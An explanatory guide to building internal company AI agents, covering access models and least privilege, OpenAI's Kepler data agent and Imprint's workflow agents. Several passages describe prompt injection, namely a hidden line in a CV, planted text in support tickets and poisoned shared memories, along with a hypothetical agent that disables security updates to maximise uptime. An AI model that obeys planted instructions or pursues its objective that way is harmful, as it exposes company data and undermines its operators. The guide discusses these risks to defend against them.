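# Building AI agents for use inside a company: data access, organisational context and upkeep

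## What an internal agent is and what its builders must decide

An internal agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a company's systems for its staff. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that runs a database query or posts a message. Companies use internal agents to answer questions from company data, sort support tickets, write reports and change records. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes an agent that the company's sales team uses to pull together call notes and account research, pick out promising new customers and draft follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox.

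Definitions of "agent" vary, but most share a core idea. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work on a person's behalf by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop".

### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales manager asks in the company's chat application how many customers cancelled last month. The message is the trigger, the event that starts a run. A trigger can also be a time of day or the arrival of a support ticket. Software around the model then builds the prompt, the text the model will receive, from the developers' standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the manager's question. The software may also use retrieval, which means finding the few stored passages relevant to a request and adding them to the prompt. Here it might find the page where the finance department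 defines a cancellation.

The model processes all this and produces either a final response or a request for a tool call, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for the company's coding agent. In the example, the first output is a tool call containing a query for the cancellations table. The software runs the query, which fails because it names a column that does not exist. The software appends the error message to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which produces a corrected query. That query works, and the software appends the result in the same way. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. The message may be the answer or a question to the manager about which month to count.

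The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software makes the call with the credentials the company has given that software. Because the model never opens the database itself, engineers can block a call in the software, whatever the model has written.

A chatbot without tools writes a reply and stops. It can draw only on its training and what the user has pasted in, and its answer can do harm only if a person acts on it. An agent can itself change a record or send an email by mistake. Some products fall in between, because they can retrieve documents and write an answer but do nothing else. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes such systems from its planned project on agents. The distinction is less clear for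 a company, because an assistant that only retrieves documents can still show employees ones they should not see.

An auditor can read a fixed script before it runs and list the permissions it needs, because a programmer has written every step. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent offers no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect composes a new one for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced by six security agencies, adds that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Many companies compromise with a code-driven workflow, in which ordinary software fixes the steps and calls a model only where the task needs judgement.

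### Whose permissions the agent uses

Every tool call reaches a company system under some identity, and the system checks that identity's permissions. Builders have three broad choices.

The simplest option to run is a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions, whoever is using the program. OpenAI's product for building shared agents lets the builder choose, for each connected application, between the account of the person running the agent and an account that all its users share. For shared accounts, OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends using a service account where possible, avoiding personal accounts, and limiting access to what the agent needs. A service account works even when nobody is logged in, but everyone who can message the agent can use the account's access through it.

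Under pass-through access, the agent works as the employee who asked and can reach only what that person can already reach. Microsoft calls this delegated access and gives the example of an application with permission to read all files. When it acts for a signed-in user, it can read only the files that user could open. But the agent gets all of the employee's access for a job that may need very little of it, including access to overshared files, which are open to more employees than their owners intended. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also advises against reusing people's credentials for agents, because nobody can then tell from the logs whether a person or an agent did something.

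The remaining choice is to give the agent its own identity and let it reach a file only if the employee may reach it and the company has also granted it to the agent. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the effective permission. The software company Red Hat built a demonstration with invented users for *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026). One user, Bob, belongs to the Finance and Admin departments and can open three of five documents. When he works through a summarising agent whose grant covers Finance and Engineering, the overlap is Finance alone, and he can reach only two documents, the quarterly financial report and a public summary. Another agent has a grant for every department but still cannot show Bob the HR guidelines, because he may not open them himself.

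In Red Hat's design, software outside the agent works out the overlap between the agent's permissions and the employee's, so the limit holds even if the model misbehaves. The access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a system within stated limits, identifies both the agent and the employee, so the logs can show both. How much this design improves on pass-through access depends on what the company allows the agent to access. If the agent can access everything, the overlap is again the employee's full access.

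The trigger can rule out some of these choices. A report that runs every night has no user whose permissions could apply. Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request without a user, while Microsoft allows background agents to run under their own identities. For access purposes, these are effectively service accounts, though they have human sponsors and log entries that mark them as agents. Agents in Slack, a workplace chat application, generally rely on shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run while the user logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. A company that puts its agent in the chat application its staff already use may therefore end up with shared access without having decided that it was the best option.

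### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers had a rule for such choices long before language models, the principle of least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and applied it to programs, each of which should have only the privileges its job requires. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to people in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

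Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error to what the program could reach. They also wanted fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. A companion principle in the same paper requires the system to check every access, and they were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and the agencies writing with it likewise warn, in the case of agents, that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an out-of-date approval.

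Wide access is dangerous even when the program that has it works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

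Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, with no way to state which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with wide access that someone without that access can get the program to use on their behalf. The code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it but became unsafe when they later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was to have users give the program a "capability", a reference that both identifies one file and authorises the program to write to it. The user at Tymshare would have had no such reference to the billing file.

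An agent with a service account is in the same position as the compiler. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

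Language models make the problem worse because an attacker may not need access to any company system. Prompt injection is text in a document or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the developers' instructions and the material it processes as one stretch of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

A job applicant, for instance, might hide a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's system to approve the CV for interview. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. The article advises assuming that some injected instructions will succeed and using ordinary software to restrict what a misled model can do.

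### The same request under four limits

Sets show how much the choice of identity matters. Return to the sales manager, and let five letters stand for five stores of company information: A is the manager's mailbox, B the support tickets, C the cancellations table, D the sales team's plans and E a file of confidential discounts. The manager may read A, B, C and D. The company has granted the agent B, C and E, because the finance team uses the agent too. Counting last month's cancellations needs only C. (Everyone may read the page that defines a cancellation, so it does not enter into the comparison.)

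In symbols, the employee's set is U = {A, B, C, D}, the agent's grant is G = {B, C, E} and the task's needs are T = {C}. The sign ∩ means "the members that both sets share".

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Beyond the employee's own access | Beyond the task's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account: G | B, C, E | E | B, E |
| Pass-through access: U | A, B, C, D | nothing | A, B, D |
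| Intersection: U ∩ G | B, C | nothing | B |
| Limit set per task: U ∩ G ∩ T | C | nothing | nothing |

Under the service account, the manager gains access to E. The agent would answer a question about discounts with information that the manager's own file permissions would block, which is Hardy's problem again, with no attacker involved. Pass-through access closes that gap but gives the agent more unneeded access than the service account did, including to the manager's mailbox. The intersection excludes both the mailbox and the discounts.

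Suppose a customer has planted an instruction in a support ticket, and the model opens that ticket while looking for cancellations. Under the service account, the planted text could make the agent fetch the discounts. Under the intersection, the agent could reach only the tickets and the cancellations table, and with a limit set per task it could not have opened the ticket. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The customer has no right to any of the five stores, so the agent would have none while reading the ticket.

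Tighter limits also block legitimate work. Under the intersection, the agent could not summarise the manager's own plans in D, because the company never gave the agent access to D. Nor could it report the average discount across all customers, which the company might be happy for the manager to see even though the file it comes from is confidential.

The limit per task is the only one of the four that fully satisfies Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, and it is the hardest to build, because a person or program must work out T before the run begins. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right permissions are easy to state, since the agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but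 by now the model's input may contain text written by a stranger, which could mislead software that derives new permissions from that input. Starting afresh is safe but discards what the agent had gathered. Booth and colleagues have asked the public the general question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need.

### Four decisions

Access is one of four things a company has to settle when it builds an internal agent, and it is connected to the other three.

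Visibility is how early and how openly the builders show the agent to its users. They can hold it back until it does well on an evaluation, a repeatable test that compares its output with a known good result. Or they can give colleagues a rough version and learn from their corrections, but then its early mistakes will happen on real systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding their access and independence as test results justify it.

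Builders must also decide how to supply organisational context, which is company-specific knowledge such as definitions, documents, code and past decisions. A model's training will not have covered, for example, what one company counts as a cancellation. Each source they connect may improve the agent's answers, but it also gives the agent more information it could reveal and may give attackers another place to plant instructions.

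Builders have to decide how little access the agent can work with. Permission to read data is separate from permission to change it, and an agent that counts cancellations doesn't need to edit them.

The objective is the job the company gives the agent, such as routing support tickets to the right team. Its wording matters because, as the agencies warn, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. A narrow objective is easier to test and maintain, and the builders can list most of the permissions the agent needs in advance. Nobody can write such a list for an agent whose job is to "help the sales team", so a loose objective tends to lead to wide access.

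## OpenAI's data agent: supplying the context behind company data

OpenAI's staff ask an internal agent called Kepler questions about company data. An employee might ask how many people used ChatGPT last week, or why that number fell. The agent finds the relevant data, writes and runs the queries, and returns an answer with its working. Staff can reach it from Slack, a web page, their programming tools or the company's internal version of ChatGPT.

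Finding the right data is hard at OpenAI's scale. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that in January the company's data platform held more than 600 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in 70,000 datasets and had over 3,500 internal users. By May it held 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, the head of the platform team. ByteByteGo gives the number of users as about 4,000 in one place and 5,500 in another.

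The agent is fairly simple. VentureBeat reported in March 2026, after interviewing Tang, that two engineers built it in three months and that AI wrote more than 70% of its code. It sends every question to one general-purpose OpenAI model, with no extra training on company data, and runs the same loop of tool calls as the agent in the sales manager's example. Most of the engineering went into giving the model organisational context.

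### Wrong answers that look right

A database table holds data in rows and columns, and analysts usually query it in SQL, the standard database language. Many of OpenAI's tables look alike. Xu, the team's technical lead, listed some of the differences in her December 2025 talk, *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*. Only some tables adjust for fraud. Some contain encrypted user IDs, which analysts may still need to match with unencrypted ones elsewhere. Others include people who used ChatGPT without logging in, though the column names may not show this.

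A query on the wrong table, unlike one that names a missing column, usually returns a plausible number and no error.

Joins can also give wrong results without raising an error. A join matches rows from two tables that share a value, such as a customer number. Suppose a customer has made two payments, of $30 and $50, and has opened three support tickets. Joining the payments table to the tickets table by customer number gives six rows, because the database pairs each payment with each ticket. Adding up the payments column then gives $240 instead of $80. Similarly, a filter for customers whose country is not Italy also drops every customer with no recorded country, because SQL does not treat a missing value as different from "Italy".

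*How OpenAI Built Their Self-Service AI Data Agent for 3,500+ Employees*, a case study from the makers of OpenMetadata, the data catalogue that OpenAI uses, gives the example of an AI agent that was asked how many ChatGPT users there were. It answered 5,062,338, when the real figure was 800 million, about 158 times as many. Anyone at OpenAI would notice an error that large, but an answer that was 10% too low because the agent used a table that leaves out one group of users could easily go into a report.

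Tests outside OpenAI have found similar weaknesses in strong agents. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), which places coding agents among many similar files, even the best agents failed to identify the right data in nearly 20% of tasks. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) examined the failures of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, in two sets of data tasks. Over 60% of those failures came from misunderstanding the task or the data, including choosing the wrong table or metric and joining on the wrong column.

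### Six layers of context

Xu and colleagues sort the context they supply into six layers. The first, table usage, holds what the data platform already records about each table: its schema (the names and types of its columns), its lineage (which tables feed it and which it feeds) and the queries staff have run on it. The schema lets the model write a query that will run, while past queries show which tables analysts combine and how. But most past queries are one-off explorations, and the agent did badly when the team supplied all of them. According to ByteByteGo, the team now ranks queries by how much it trusts them. Those behind heavily used dashboards come first, because data scientists usually wrote them and many people rely on them.

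The second layer consists of human annotations, in which experts describe a table's known problems and its intended business meaning, which past queries don't show. People have to keep these descriptions current, which Xu called incredibly tedious with 70,000 tables. Outdated descriptions had led the agent to bad results, so the team now automatically generates as much of the material as it can.

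Neither layer reliably captures what a table leaves out. If a program discards some rows before filling a table, the rule it follows appears in its code but not in the table. The third layer therefore comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads the code that produces the tables. For each table, it records the purpose, what one row stands for, how fresh the data is and when to use a different table. It can find, for instance, that a table covers ChatGPT traffic only from OpenAI's own products, or that some fields are empty when a signal arrives too late.

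According to ByteByteGo, the code-reading job runs every night in batches of 100 to 200 tables and takes five to ten minutes per table. If Codex processes all the tables in a batch at the same time, and the batches one after another, covering all 90,000 tables would take more than 37 hours even with 200 tables per batch and five minutes per table. This is consistent with a diagram by Xu and colleagues in which only popular tables enter the process. Rarely used tables may therefore have less detailed descriptions.

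The agent searches the fourth layer, institutional knowledge, for information that code does not contain, such as why a number changed. This layer consists of Slack conversations, Google Docs and pages in Notion, a note-sharing application. These record product launches, outages, internal code names and the official definitions of important metrics. One employee asked why use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other applications, had dipped in December. The agent replied that the system had undercounted since 13 November 2025 because of a logging fault. With only the usage table, the agent could have mistaken the undercount for a fall in demand.

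Memory, the fifth layer, holds corrections that are hard to work out from the other sources. In one case, the agent needed to select the users in a particular experiment but did not know the exact text that identified them. It tried approximate matches until someone supplied the right text, which it could then save.

Any of this stored material can be missing or out of date, for instance when somebody created a table that morning, so the sixth layer is live information. The agent can query the table directly to see its columns and contents, or check the systems that schedule and run data jobs to find out whether a job has finished.

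### From daily preparation to an answer

The descriptions of 70,000 tables would not fit in a model's input, so the team prepares them in advance. A daily job merges the first three layers into one description per table. An embedding model then converts each description into a vector (a list of numbers), such that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector. The software finds the table descriptions with the closest vectors and also searches for exact words, which can find a code name that a search by meaning would miss. It retrieves relevant memories as well. A separate service searches the company documents, which the team has split into short passages, and checks that the employee may read each one. The model receives the selected material with the question and begins its loop of tool calls.

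This is faster and cheaper than searching every table each time, but the agent may never consider the right table if its description is not retrieved. Supplying many more descriptions is not an easy fix. Tang told VentureBeat that in the team's evaluations the agent did better with less context, provided that it was accurate and well chosen. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* also reports that stored context can improve an agent's results, but makes the system considerably more expensive to run. That experiment built its context from only 12 datasets, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with tens of thousands.

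OpenAI took a different approach when it turned the internal agent into a product in September 2026. *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the product combines material from the customer's systems when someone asks a question, and builds no lasting store of context. It takes business terms and metric definitions from sources the customer already maintains, so it has much less information to use if the customer has never written its definitions down.

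### What a saved correction can do

Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with a question about how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator on each of the past 30 days. Without memory, a screenshot shows the agent still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds because it had already stored which tables to use. That is a reduction of at least about 94%. But the company chose this single question, and Xu and colleagues do not report the average time saved or compare the accuracy of the two runs.

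A memory usually begins with a correction. In an example similar to one from Xu's talk, an employee tells the agent that its count of daily users should include only people who sent a message, leave out external accounts and use Pacific time. The agent offers to save the correction, and the employee confirms. Users can also write memories themselves and edit them later.

A personal memory affects only one user's answers, while a global memory can affect everyone's. Xu also described a level in between, for the members of one Slack channel, which is not in the January account. Personal memories keep potentially private information out of other people's answers and let two analysts use different definitions for different jobs.

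A wrong global memory could distort answers across the company. Suppose the employee's definition of a daily user suited only one study but was saved for everyone. Colleagues in finance who asked for daily users would then get a smaller number, and if they compared it with last quarter's report, they would see a fall that had not happened. Asking the agent again would not expose the error, because it would probably apply the same memory. An attacker could also plant text in a document that leads the agent to suggest a false memory. If one employee confirmed it for global use, it could affect everyone's answers long after the conversation ended.

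Confirmation protects against this only if the person confirming knows whether the correction holds for everyone. Xu said her team also does some auditing and removes poor or conflicting memories in a separate clean-up job, though a bad memory can affect answers until that job runs. The model can also disregard a memory that conflicts with the rest of its context, and Xu said she had seen it do so. When an audience member asked how the team knew that memory had not made answers worse, she said, "There are bad memories too, absolutely." At the time, the team was looking at evaluations to test memory specifically.

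### Testing against a reference query

For each question in the main evaluation, a team member writes a reference SQL query that produces the right result. The test software sends the question to the agent, runs the query the agent writes, and compares both the query and its result with the reference. The team runs these tests throughout development and also uses them to catch drops in quality in the live system.

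An invented example shows why the software compares both. A table called `subscriptions` records when five customers subscribed: Ana on 28 February 2026, Ben on 1 March, Chloe on 14 March, Dev on 30 March and Eli on 2 April. The question is how many subscribed in March, and the answer is three. Each query below counts the rows that meet its condition.

| Query | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
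| Reference | `started_at >= DATE '2026-03-01' AND started_at < DATE '2026-04-01'` | 3 |
| Agent's first version | `year(started_at) = 2026 AND month(started_at) = 3` | 3, plus an extra column with the date of the first subscription |
| Agent's second version | `started_at BETWEEN DATE '2026-03-01' AND DATE '2026-03-31'` | 3 |

The reference and the agent's first version are both correct, although they share little text and return different columns. A test that required identical text or identical output would wrongly fail the agent.

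The second version gives the right number by luck. Because `started_at` includes the time of day, the database treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, so the query would miss anyone who subscribed later on the 31st. Nobody did in this data, so only comparing the queries reveals the mistake.

To make that comparison, OpenAI's software first converts each query into a tree of its grammatical parts, which removes differences in layout. The two correct conditions would still produce different trees, so a language model grades the result by judging whether the differences matter, then gives a score and an explanation. Xu said the grader allows some leeway where, for example, one query returns a whole number and the other a decimal, since this matters only for some questions. Because the grader is a model, it can also make mistakes.

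The team also reads the agent's reasoning when a test fails. In one test, the agent kept choosing a curated table, which analysts had tidied for general use, although the reference query used the raw data. Its reasoning showed that it thought the question was about a dashboard, for which the curated table would have been sensible.

The test questions cover the most common and important metrics, such as ChatGPT's weekly users, so they help catch errors in the numbers most people rely on. They are less useful for judging how the agent handles an unusual question about a rarely used table, where it may also have the least context. A reference query also can't establish whether the agent has correctly explained why a number rose.

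The team relied on people to cover some of these gaps. Because the agent's early responses were not as good, the team gave it first to data scientists, who could recognise a wrong answer. It then opened the agent to other departments one at a time, preparing context for each. Early users also showed the team that many questions needed only a document or the name of the group that controls access to a table. The team had assumed that every question needed a calculation, so the agent ran pointless queries on these questions until the team changed the design.

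Xu and colleagues give no accuracy figures in their January account, such as the pass rate on these tests or the share of live answers that were wrong. Xu had said in her talk that the agent was right "most of the time". The team later estimated that the agent saved two to four hours of work per query. VentureBeat reported that estimate without explaining how the team had reached it.

When the product came out in September, Kerner found that OpenAI had still published no accuracy figure for it. The company told him that it compared the product's results with those of its own data tools. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) does report uptake, with nearly all of the company's product team and over two-thirds of its sales and marketing organisation using such agents to analyse data. Wide use suggests that employees find the agents helpful, but they could be relying on wrong answers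 that nobody has noticed.

### What the agent can reach, and how users can check it

Kepler uses pass-through access, and Tang told VentureBeat that it always works with the user's personal token. It therefore inherits any mistakes in employees' permissions.

If the employee lacks access to a table, the agent may say which group to join or use another dataset that the employee is allowed to see. Using another dataset lets the work continue, but it brings back the problem of similar tables. The substitute may count something slightly different, so the employee needs to know that the agent switched datasets.

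Table permissions do not cover everything the agent uses. For example, a past query may contain a customer's ID, and the agent might show that query to someone who cannot open the table. The team therefore removes sensitive details from past queries before storing them.

Slack creates another gap, because colleagues in a channel can read answers the agent produced with the asker's permissions. Xu described software that removes personal information from these answers and links to a separate page where only people with access to the tables can see the full results. By March, Tang said the agent did not appear in public channels.

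The agent has much less freedom to change data than to read it. It can write only to a temporary test area. The team wipes this area periodically, and users cannot share its contents. If the agent misunderstood a request or followed an instruction hidden in a document, it therefore could not alter the company's real tables.

The agent lists its assumptions and steps, and links to the results of each query, so that users can check its answer. It also shows its reasoning as it works, so a user who sees it choose the wrong table can interrupt. These features help most when the user knows the data. A salesperson who cannot write SQL can open the raw results, but may not realise that the table excludes logged-out users.

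### Fewer tools, looser instructions and readable code

Xu and colleagues draw three lessons from building the agent. The first is to avoid overlapping tools. The team first connected around 40 tools, and the model often picked the wrong one or received conflicting answers from tools that did similar jobs. ByteByteGo reports that cutting the set to about 13 and removing the duplicates fixed the problem.

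Xu explained that some of the near-duplicates differed mainly in whether they used the user's permissions or a service account's. A person may see why both are useful, but the model could not reliably tell them apart. The choice also determines what data the agent can reach, which is a good reason for the builders to make that choice themselves.

The second lesson is to give the agent a goal instead of a list of steps. Detailed instructions made its answers worse, because questions that looked alike often needed different treatment and the model followed the instructions even when they didn't fit. The team switched to more general guidance and let the model choose how to answer each question. Hard-coding the steps can still work well for a task that runs the same way each time, but employees' questions to Kepler vary too much for that.

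The team still gives the agent some instructions. Tang described overconfidence as a serious problem, with the model often settling on a table too early and starting its analysis. The team now uses the prompt to tell it to check more sources first, and found that more time spent comparing tables produced better results. For routine jobs such as weekly business reports, employees can also save and reuse a set of instructions, which keeps the results consistent across users.

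The remaining lesson is that the meaning of data lies in the code that produces it. Having a coding agent read that code worked at OpenAI partly because a single codebase produces every table on the platform, and data engineers enforce shared conventions and watch for duplicate or unclear columns. A company that fills its tables from manual uploads and several suppliers' products would have no such codebase. Tang advises companies with scattered or inconsistent data to put it in order before investing in an agent.

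## Imprint's workflow agents: open prompts, open logs and ordinary code

OpenAI gives Kepler a goal and lets the model choose the steps. Imprint, which runs credit cards under other companies' brands, has instead moved control of some of its internal agents from the model into ordinary code. Unlike Kepler, most of Imprint's agents wait for an event, such as a new support ticket, and then carry out one small task.

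Will Larson, Imprint's chief technology officer, described the system in December 2025 in *Facilitating AI adoption at Imprint* and has written about it regularly since. He is frank about what went wrong, but he built much of the system himself and gives few measurements of how well the agents work.

### One service, many small agents

All the agents run on a single service of about 3,000 lines of Python. The service is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing in memory between requests. Larson first tried Zapier, a commercial product for linking applications, but found that it gave too little control over the details. Much of the Python handles such details, including the formatting of Slack messages.

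The instalment on triggers in Larson's series *Building an internal agent* lists five kinds, in the order he added them: changes to pages in Notion, messages in Slack, changes to tickets in Jira (a program for tracking tasks), emoji reactions to Slack messages, and scheduled times. When someone marks a design document as ready for review, for example, an agent can assign reviewers or comment on the text. If someone adds the Jira emoji to a Slack conversation, an agent turns it into a ticket and uses a central set of routing instructions to pick a team. Larson calls those instructions imperfect, but thinks an agent following them is much better than the average employee at routing work across many teams.

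Each trigger has a configuration that sets the agent's prompt, the tools it may use and whether the model's last message goes to Slack or nowhere. The service then runs the usual loop of tool calls, up to a limit. An agent at Imprint is little more than a trigger, a prompt and a list of tools, so adding one takes little new code.

Several companies sell or give away ready-made agent frameworks. In *Building internal agents* (2026), Larson says he doesn't regret writing his own because the code is simple. He still advises other companies to build one to learn from, throw it away and then try an existing framework.

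### From a poor answer to a corrected prompt

Imprint keeps every agent's prompt in one Notion database, where every employee can read all of them and edit most of them. Staff can see what other teams' agents do and copy the useful parts. A prompt also belongs to a whole team, so anyone on the helpdesk can improve the helpdesk's prompt without knowing Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Because the prompts are in one place, engineers can spot an awkward workaround that keeps recurring, which usually means a tool is missing or hard to use.

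Nearly every prompt ends with an instruction to link to the prompt in the reply. Suppose a customer cannot add a card to their phone, and the agent that sorts support tickets sends the ticket to the payments team. Someone on that team opens the link in the agent's comment and finds the prompt's table of problems and the teams that handle them. The table still lists phone wallets under payments because it predates the company's mobile team. The employee corrects that row. The service fetches the prompt afresh for each run, so the next such ticket goes to the mobile team without an engineer's help.

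If the prompt looks right, the employee can check what the agent did in a Slack channel named #ai-logs. The service posts each run's tool calls there with their inputs, though it may shorten long inputs. The employee might see, for example, that the agent had searched for the mobile team under an old name.

The #ai-logs channel was the second of three attempts at logging that Larson describes in another part of *Building an internal agent*. At first the only logs were in the company's AWS account, where even many engineers did not know to look. The channel made the runs visible, but people still had to dig through the linked AWS logs to answer basic questions. Imprint then added Datadog, a monitoring product that displays each step of a run. Larson calls this a massive improvement, but Imprint mostly limits Datadog accounts to its technology staff, so many of the people who own prompts cannot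 open the best record of what their agents did. He thinks this matters little because few people without an account would be debugging an agent anyway, though that may be partly because they have no account.

Open logs can also expose private information. The agents work in some private Slack channels, and Larson found that the hard part was keeping every trace of those conversations out of the logs. He writes that leaking private messages would have been a quick way to lose trust. Even outside private channels, a search input might contain a customer's name.

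Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has taken openness further. In a 2026 account quoted by Simon Willison, its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, describes a coding agent called River that does not work in direct messages, so employees have to use it in public channels. Colleagues can search the conversations, join in and learn from watching. More than 100 people are in the channel where Lütke works with it.

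Larson reports in *Building internal agents* that by January 2026, most improvements to Imprint's agents came from responding quickly to complaints in a Slack channel and skimming each day's runs to see how people were getting on with the agents. He had intended prompt owners' edits to be the main source of improvement, but they came second. When staff reported a bug, the cause was often an ambiguous prompt that they could in principle have fixed themselves.

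### Who can change the prompt and who can change the tools

Engineers keep each agent's list of tools in a Git repository, where a colleague reviews every change. Changes that pass the automated tests go live automatically.

Larson gives two reasons for treating tools more strictly than prompts. First, people write unreliable prompts when an agent has many tools they don't fully understand. For example, the `exit_early` tool ends a run, which is useful when a message needs no response, but a badly worded instruction can make the agent stop before it has done its job. The `slack_chat` tool posts messages in other channels, so an agent can use it to pass a question to the right team, but it can also spam the company. Second, security becomes more complicated as the tools become more powerful.

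Under this split, any employee can change an agent's instructions, but changing its capabilities requires reviewed code. The risk depends on how much an agent can do with the tools it already has. Larson says tools are approved for each agent but does not mention the permissions of the employee who triggers the agent. If the tools use shared accounts, anyone who can edit a prompt can direct how the agent uses those accounts.

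Someone could, for example, edit the ticket-sorting prompt to make the agent also post the text of each ticket, including customers' details, in a channel of their choice. This would be another confused deputy problem, with an edited prompt in place of a file name. An attacker who took over one employee's Notion account could do the same. A careless edit is probably the more common danger, because it takes effect on the next run without a colleague reading it first. Notion keeps earlier versions, so staff can undo a bad edit, but only if they notice it.

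Larson expects Imprint to restrict who can edit its most important prompts. The company can require a sensitive agent to use a prompt stored in Git, where changes need review, but if the helpdesk's prompt moved there, the helpdesk would again need someone who knows Git to fix a row in a table. Engineers could also limit what the tools can do, for instance by listing in the configuration the channels where each agent may post. That would protect the company whatever the prompt contained, and staff could keep editing prompts freely.

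### Checks on names, code changes and finished runs

One recurring workaround in Imprint's prompts concerned people's names. A person writes "@Will Larson", but Slack needs an identifier such as U12345 and offers no direct way to look one up by name. Larson was comfortable finding identifiers and pasting them into prompts, but most of his colleagues were not.

Names are ambiguous, too, because each Slack user can have a display name, a username and a real name. Suppose one employee's display name is Sam, while another has the real name Sam and the display name Sammy. Software that checks employees one by one and accepts a match in any field could notify Sammy by mistake. Larson avoids this by searching all display names first, then all usernames and finally all real names.

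Larson gave the model three tools for looking up names, including one that can match names with typos, but the agents still made mistakes. The service therefore checks every response before sending it. If the response refers to a user or channel that does not exist, the service adds the invalid names to the model's input and runs the loop again with only the lookup tools available. Larson says the agents became consistent only after he added this check. The check can confirm that a name belongs to someone at Imprint, but not that it belongs to the right person.

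Formatting caused similar trouble because Slack and Jira each accept only their own style of markup. Prompt writers had been repeating the same formatting instructions, so Larson moved them into the tools. In December 2025 the service did not yet check the result, and messages still occasionally displayed badly. Imprint says on its technology blog that details like these decide whether staff use a tool or abandon it.

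Imprint also runs evaluations whenever an engineer proposes a change to the agents' code. In the testing part of *Building an internal agent*, Larson explains that each evaluation gives the agent a situation and mock tools that return prepared results. Software checks whether the agent called the expected tools, and a model judges qualities such as friendliness. The results are informative when every test passes or every test fails, but most runs produce a mix of passes and failures. Larson attributes this partly to loosely written tests and partly to the agents, which can behave differently each time. The company uses the results as a guide and does not let a failure block a change.

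He has considered retrying failed tests and accepting an agent that passes at least once in three attempts. This would let Imprint block changes that fail, but it would set a low bar. An agent that gives users a bad result on half of their requests would still pass the test 87.5% of the time, because its chance of failing three independent attempts is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

The evaluations start when someone changes the code, so editing a prompt in Notion does not trigger them. Checking every finished run would help fill this gap. In January 2026 Imprint's dashboards showed how often each workflow ran, which tools it used and what errors occurred, but the company had no check on whether a run had achieved its purpose. Larson called such a check the necessary next step. He thought it would be most useful for chatbots, because people can ask them almost anything and engineers cannot write a test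 for every question in advance.

### The pull request marks

Experience with an agent that did a very simple job persuaded Larson to use the model less. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the main version. Imprint's engineers post links to their pull requests in a Slack channel when they want a quick review. After a merge, someone was supposed to add a "merged" emoji to the message so that other reviewers could skip it, but people often forgot.

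Larson wrote an agent to add the emoji. In the part of *Building an internal agent* that compares code with models, he gives its prompt, which had four steps:

1. Get the last ten messages in the channel.
2. If a message contains exactly one link to a pull request, extract the link.
3. Look up the status of each pull request on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.
4. Add the emoji to the message if the pull request is merged or closed.

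The agent usually did this correctly, but it sometimes marked a pull request that was still open. Reviewers then ignored that request and left its author waiting.

A few such errors make all the marks unreliable. Suppose the channel has ten pull requests, six merged and four open, and the agent marks the six correctly but also marks one of the open ones. Six of its seven marks are right, but a reviewer who trusts them will look at only the three unmarked requests and miss the fourth open one. To be sure of finding every open request, the reviewer has to check all ten, which the marks were supposed to make unnecessary.

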